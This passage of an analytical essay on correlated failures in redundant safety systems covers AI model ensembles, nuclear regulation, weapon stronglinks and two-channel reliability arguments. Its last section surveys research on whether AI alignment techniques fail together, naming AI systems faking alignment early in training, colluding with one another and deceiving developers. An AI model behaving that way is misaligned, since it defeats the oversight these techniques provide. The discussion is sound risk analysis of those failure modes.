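The test itself can also cause models to make the same errors. Two of the ten hardest law questions concerned a government resolution that the models had not received, and another depended on a court ruling from after their training. A further question had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Using different models would not have helped with any of these. In their own data, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly having the wrong recorded answer. Removing those questions barely changed the shared errors.

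The models also all tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at around a million. This tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that each model repeated on a question. With this tendency removed, the average errors of different models on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

### Which differences help

Choosing models from different companies is the easiest remedy but does little by itself. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.44. The best judges tended to fail on the same sentences, so the seven were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges.

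Bugaud got a slightly better result by removing near-duplicates. Eight models, one from each family, did almost as well as all 17 on one benchmark, equally well on another and 0.7 points worse on a third. Using one model per family therefore saves money and loses little accuracy. Bugaud calculates that the 17 models are equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. The formula for averages, which Bugaud did not use, would give about 1.7 on the main benchmark.

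Fortuna and Bertalanič found a modest gain from mixing designs. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of just one of those models had on average. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Adding randomness to make one model's answers more varied changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

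Letting models confer can hide the errors they share. In the same experiments, each model first answered alone, then saw its teammates' answers and revised its own in two further rounds. Disagreement within teams fell by 93%, but the error that teammates shared on each question barely changed. A user who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident for no good reason. Kohli also found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering raised their correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy.

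Ensembles help in some cases. On questions about text in images, an accuracy-weighted vote of Bugaud's 17 models scored 85.9%, compared with 82.9% for the best single model. On general questions about images, the gain was only 0.4 points. Voting gained about 2.2 points by correcting the best model's mistakes but lost about 2.0 points by outvoting it when it was right. On a third benchmark, which tests reasoning about how objects relate, voting did slightly worse than the best model.

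Bugaud did better by training a small program to choose among the candidate answers, using information such as how many families supported each one and how accurate those models usually were. This program beat the best single model on all three benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.6 points. It has to be trained on questions with known answers, so it works best when new questions resemble those.

Selecting models for complementary errors also requires questions with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues built groups one model at a time, each time adding the one that gave the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, the best group of five was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models together, which did about as well as the best model alone. Choosing for low redundancy without giving enough weight to other information brought in much weaker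 models and did worse. Larger groups also did worse, partly because 12 models can give 4,096 patterns of yes-or-no answers, most of which were too rare to learn from.

Researchers measured all these gains on tasks where models fail often. Safety-critical uses need much lower failure rates, and most of the published work on those uses is about the vision systems of self-driving cars.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares two kinds of diversity in a driving simulator. One system ran a single detection model on images from five cameras, and the other ran five different models on images from one camera. A single model's detections were wrong or missing for 19.4% of objects. All five versions were wrong on 9.7% of objects in the five-camera system and 4.4% in the five-model system.

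Models with similar designs shared more errors. Two models from the YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, while FCOS and SSD, which differ more in design, were both wrong on 7.1%. The published figures imply that the YOLO pair failed together at least 3.8 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and FCOS and SSD at least 1.8 times as often.

These figures are what a perfect method of combining the detections could achieve. With actual voting, a group of four different models scored 0.609 on a standard measure of detection quality, compared with 0.588 for the best single model. Adding a fifth model reduced the group's score to 0.559. Voting across cameras gave worse results than the center camera alone, partly because the scoring used the center camera's view, and objects appear in slightly different places in the other cameras' views.

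Different types of sensor offer a stronger kind of diversity because they depend on different physics. For example, direct sunlight can blind a camera without affecting radar. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can largely make up for a camera that is out of position. But because cameras and lidar both depend on light, very strong light overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar at the same time, and it significantly increased safety violations in those tests.

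Other failures begin after the sensors have collected their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and calibration faults that shift where objects appear to be. Each sensor can seem to work correctly while the combined data is wrong. A car with three types of sensor therefore needs separate checks on its calibration and timing, since adding a fourth type would not fix those faults.

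## Deciding what probability to credit

An assessor who can't show that two devices fail independently still has to decide what failure probability to credit to the pair. One approach is to reserve part of the allowed failure probability for causes that defeat both devices, and to multiply the devices' probabilities only for the remaining failures.

### The beta factor

The beta factor (β) is the share of one item's failures whose cause also takes out the other item. If each item fails with probability *p*, then

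P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes. The second covers accidents in which both items happen to fail for separate reasons, and it treats those failures as independent. This table gives the number of double failures in a million accidents:

| Beta factor | Each device fails once in 1,000 | Each fails once in 2,000 | Each fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
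| 0.1% | 2 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 11 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 101 | 50 | 10 |

If each device fails once in a thousand accidents, a beta factor of 1% gives about 1.1 double failures in 100,000 accidents, and 10% gives about one in 10,000. Walske's limit is one in a million. Two devices that each fail exactly once in a thousand accidents reach that limit by coincidence alone, which leaves no room for shared causes. If each fails once in 2,000 accidents, coincidence accounts for a quarter of the limit, and the rest allows a beta factor of about 0.15%.

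The beta factor can rise as devices improve. Suppose a device fails in 1,000 of a million accidents, and 10 of those failures have a cause that also defeats its partner. If better inspection halves the failures by catching only defects that affect one device, the 10 shared failures remain and the beta factor rises from 1% to 2%.

Engineers can estimate the factor by counting failures when equipment fails fairly often. If six of the 200 failures a company recorded among its paired pumps had a cause that also stopped the other pump, the estimate would be 3%. Nobody can do this for stronglinks, because producing enough failures to count would take millions of trials.

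The figures an assessor might borrow from other systems vary widely. When one of the 1986 student programs failed, any given other program also failed about 2% of the time. In the 2026 repeat with AI agents, the figure was about 15%. Dependence can differ greatly between pairs of faults even within one project. Bishop describes measurements in which researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the reactor-protection programs from England, Norway and Finland. Some pairs caused far more coincident failures than independence predicts, and others caused far fewer.

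### Caps on the credit for redundancy

A regulator can also limit the reliability operators claim for a safety system, however many backups it has. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, does this for civil nuclear plants. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), operators should generally claim no better than one common-cause failure per 100,000 demands (occasions when the safety system has to act).

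ONR chose that figure as the lowest that available data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system. It suggests that one in 10,000 or even one in 1,000 may be more suitable for a complex or novel system. If each of two redundant parts fails once in 1,000 demands, a cap of one in 100,000 corresponds to a beta factor of about 1%. With a cap of one in 1,000, the operator gets no credit for the second part.

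ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors, applies the cap to a single system, even if that system contains diverse parts. ONR would accept a failure probability below one in 100,000 for a single system only in exceptional cases and with very strong justification. An operator who needs a lower probability should consider adding another, different system. For faults likely to occur more than once in a thousand years, ONR generally expects at least two diverse systems.

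These rules don't apply to US weapons, but they raise an awkward question about stronglinks. If two stronglinks count as parts of a single system, the cap would be one in 100,000 at best, ten times Walske's limit. To have them count as two systems, the designers would need to show that no common cause could stop the second from working after the first had failed. ONR's guide lists four kinds of dependence to look for:

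- Functional dependence comes from shared services, such as a power supply.
- Spatial dependence comes from sharing a location.
- Inherent dependence comes from sharing a principle of operation or a way of failing.
- Human dependence comes from a mistake in design, manufacture or maintenance that affects both.

Stronglinks have some advantage in the first category, because they block energy without needing power. They do poorly in the second, because both have to fit inside the same weapon casing, whereas a reactor's two backup generators can go in separate buildings. Even separate buildings have limits. ONR cites the 2011 Fukushima disaster as a single event that disrupted every safety system, regardless of diversity or separation.

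Purchasing can also undo diversity. ONR wants operators to show, where practicable, that the parts of diverse systems don't come from the same subcontractor. This is difficult when suppliers around the world buy from one another, and two pumps with different brand names may contain the same bearing. US stronglinks have had a similar problem, since one production agency made both devices in a pair.

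The numerical cap may soon be less prominent. The principle on common-cause failure in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, contains no figure. Under this principle, the possibility of common-cause failure limits a system's reliability however many backups it has, and claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diversity and segregation. The final version is due this month, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

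This doesn't necessarily mean ONR will accept bolder claims. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) describes a general effort to shorten the principles and separate them from detailed guidance, and the 2023 guide still contains the caps. But without a figure in the principles, more may depend on each inspector's judgment. A fixed cap is crude because it treats a well-separated system much like a poorly separated one, but it stops an operator from claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of failure just by adding backups.

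Software needs separate treatment because every copy of a program contains the same faults. Two copies given the same input have a beta factor of essentially 100% for those faults. The draft principles call for sound development methods and an independent assessment of the development process and the finished system. If an operator can't show that one programmed system is reliable enough, it may use two diverse systems with a less demanding reliability target for each. The design should then make it possible to show that the two don't share faults, for example because they use different technologies.

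The draft also covers parts that have no backup, such as a reactor's pressure vessel. ONR acknowledges that engineers often can't calculate a plausible failure frequency for these parts, because so few have failed. Operators have to show that the part is as free of defects as possible, can tolerate any defects it has, and would hold in the most demanding situations. This resembles Sandia's argument from materials and physics, except that ONR asks for an engineering judgment that failure is extremely unlikely and doesn't convert that judgment into a probability of one in a million. ONR also advises operators to avoid depending on such claims where they can.

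### A channel that might be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to justify multiplying probabilities for some pairs. The idea came from Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which either of two protection systems can shut down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might reasonably have claimed that it had no design faults.

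Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. "Perfect" here means that B will never fail to act when safety requires it, however long it operates. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
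4. B either has a fault or doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. A's failure on one demand therefore doesn't change the chance that B is imperfect.

So

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

This avoids the problem in the varying-difficulty rule. A hard demand would make both A and an ordinary second channel more likely to fail, but it can't make B more likely to contain a fault, because B was finished before the demand arose.

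Step 4 treats both probabilities as known numbers. In practice assessors are unsure of them, and a doubt about one channel can spread to the other. If A fails in testing, for example, they might wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the safety requirements that both channels have to meet. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the assessors' probability that some shared fault defeats both channels:

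P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

In their example, C is one in 100,000, A fails once in 1,000 demands, and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the last two probabilities gives another one in 100,000, and adding C makes the total about two in 100,000.

The two probabilities need different kinds of evidence. Testers can support a failure probability for A down to about one in 10,000 by running it on a realistic sample of demands. For B, the evidence might include a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and tests that reveal no failures. If B fails even one test, it is not perfect and the developers have to replace it. Littlewood and Rushby considered probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 to be credible, but acknowledged that nobody had experience of assessing them.

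That lack of experience is a serious weakness. B is a single design that is either perfect or not, so no one can test it repeatedly to see how often it turns out imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that a similar development process might produce and asking what fraction would contain a fault. That fraction would be meaningful, but to estimate it an assessor would need a good record of comparable programs, including faults found only after years of use.

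The result is also an average over the assessors' doubts, so it can hide a bad case. In the example, leaving C aside, there is a 99% chance that B is perfect, so the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, in which case the cautious assumption gives a system failure probability of one in 1,000. The average is one in 100,000, but no actual system would fail at that rate. If 50 reactors used the same B, a fault in it would affect all 50. A government with a stockpile of weapons that share a stronglink design might care more about the 1% case than about the average.

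A third problem is that C can make up almost all of the total. If A's failure probability and B's probability of imperfection were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million. With C still at one in 100,000, the total would remain slightly above one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby thought C might plausibly be as low as one in 10 million. They chose one in 100,000, which matches the British limit, to allow for any remaining links between the assessors' doubts about the two channels.

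An aircraft incident shows why C is hard to reduce. On February 8, 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge. Both had known faults, and the one in charge couldn't transmit its commands. A separate device measured the fuel and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

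Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which affected the requirements for both the control computers and the warning computer. Proving that each program met its requirements would not have exposed the mistake. They recommend checking properties more directly tied to safety, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks, but engineers can specify those incorrectly too.

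Another version of the argument doesn't require assessors to assume that their doubts are independent. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo summarized it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million. The argument gives little information about the remaining 15%. If the system failed once in 10,000 demands in those cases, its average failure probability would be about 1.5 in 100,000, or about 1,500 times the claimed figure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

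Stronglinks are simple, but they don't fit the argument well. Littlewood and Rushby leave out physical breakdowns, which they consider a small and well-understood risk compared with design faults. But physical damage is the main concern for a stronglink in a crash. An assessor would therefore have to limit the claim to a stated set of accidents, such as fires below a certain temperature, and count a badly made device as imperfect.

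Suppose that within those limits, one stronglink has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect and the other fails in one accident in 1,000. The product is one in a million. Adding C brings the total to 1.1 in a million if C is one in 10 million, which is slightly over Walske's limit, and to 11 in a million if C is one in 100,000. The assessor would also need to justify step 4 again for individual devices, because a production fault could make one stronglink imperfect and also weaken its partner.

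### Four kinds of pair

The evidence available to an assessor depends on what the pair consists of:

| Pair | Evidence about each item | Evidence about shared failures | Likely shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stronglinks | Known material properties and a limited number of destructive tests | Differences in design, with almost no failures to count | The same crash, production agency or list of accidents |
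| Two programs | Large numbers of realistic tests | Measured coincident failures, mostly in programs much less reliable than safety requires | The same specification and hard inputs |
| Two trained models | Scores on questions with known answers | Plenty of measured coincident failures, at high error rates | Similar training, misleading questions and missing information |
| One mechanical device and one program | Physical tests for one and large numbers of realistic tests for the other | Different kinds of design fault, but few measurements | The same requirements, surroundings or maintenance |

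For two stronglinks, the physical evidence about each device is good, and there is a reasonable case that they share few failures. But an assessor would have to rely heavily on judgment to arrive at a beta factor of 0.15%. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether to credit the pair with a failure probability of one in 100,000 or something closer to one in a million.

Two programs are much easier to test, so it is easier to discover that they fail together. If each failed on one input in 1,000 and the 2% share from the student programs applied, they would fail together on about 2 inputs in 100,000. With the 15% share from the AI agents' programs, that would rise to about 15 in 100,000. These figures are only illustrations because, as Butler and Finelli warned, a result for fairly unreliable programs may not hold for very reliable ones.

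Raising the chance that each program is fault-free helps. Bishop calculates that if each has a 90% chance of being fault-free, there is a 99% chance that at least one program in a pair is. But this calculation multiplies two 10% chances, so it assumes that faults occur independently in the two programs. If half of all faults came from mistakes in a shared specification, the chance that both programs were faulty would be over 5% rather than 1%.

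The measured errors of trained models overlap so much that multiplying two models' error rates has little justification. When one of the nine judges in Kohli's experiment was wrong, another was typically wrong more than half the time. A model that has already made mistakes in tests also cannot serve as the possibly perfect channel, but it could serve as channel A, with a simple and thoroughly checked device as channel B. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar arrangement for aircraft, in which a simple monitor checks a complex system and raises an alarm if that system becomes unsafe.

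The argument that two safeguards will fail for different reasons is strongest for the mechanical device and the program. For example, a pressurized tank might have a spring-loaded relief valve and a program that shuts off the inflow. An unusual sequence of sensor readings could make the program fail without affecting the spring, and corrosion could make the valve stick without affecting the code. But if an engineer set the maximum pressure too high in both designs, both would act too late. A fire could also damage both the valve and the computer.

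Bishop similarly argues for diversity at the level of the whole system. Two programs written to the same specification give no protection against an error in that specification, but two systems that protect a plant in different ways give some. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Under ONR's draft, the most important safety systems should preferably detect a fault through different measurements, such as temperature and pressure. If the tank's valve and program each have a failure probability of one in 1,000, and shared causes add one in 100,000, the credited probability of both failing would be about 1.1 in 100,000.

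Littlewood and Rushby point out that a second channel that can shut down a reactor on its own can also do so needlessly. For two stronglinks, either of which can prevent detonation on its own, the equivalent is a dud weapon.

### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers now apply the same reasoning about backups to alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Since no technique is fully dependable, developers combine several. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the potential gain with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures were independent, the probability of all ten failing together would be 1 in 10 billion. If they were perfectly correlated, it would still be 0.1.

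To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost, including any loss of performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.
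- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Systems apply what they learned from alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
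| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results | 2 | 0 |

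The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training methods, but five of the seven conditions could cause all three to fail. Dung and Mai therefore consider it risky to rely on these three alone. Scientist AI and iterated amplification are vulnerable to fewer of the conditions, but both are expensive, and developers might not use them. Dangerous generalization from alignment training could cause every technique except Scientist AI to fail.

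Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because in their table only dangerous generalization clearly defeats both. However, two techniques with different weaknesses can still fail together, just as one stronglink might fail from fire and the other from crushing in the same crash. Collusion between models could defeat debate, and early deception could defeat representation engineering. A model inclined to deceive its developers might also be inclined to collude, so both could easily occur together.

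The table is also less certain than it looks. It shows no problem with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that the method may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory and don't estimate how likely each condition is or how often it would defeat a technique. An assessor can use their list to look for shared causes, as with Brewer's ten kinds of difference between stronglinks, but can't calculate a beta factor from it.

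Littlewood and Rushby's shared term would still be useful here. Suppose an assessor estimates a 5% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques in the opening example. The chance that all ten fail is then at least 5%, and adding ten more techniques with the same weakness would not bring it below 5%.
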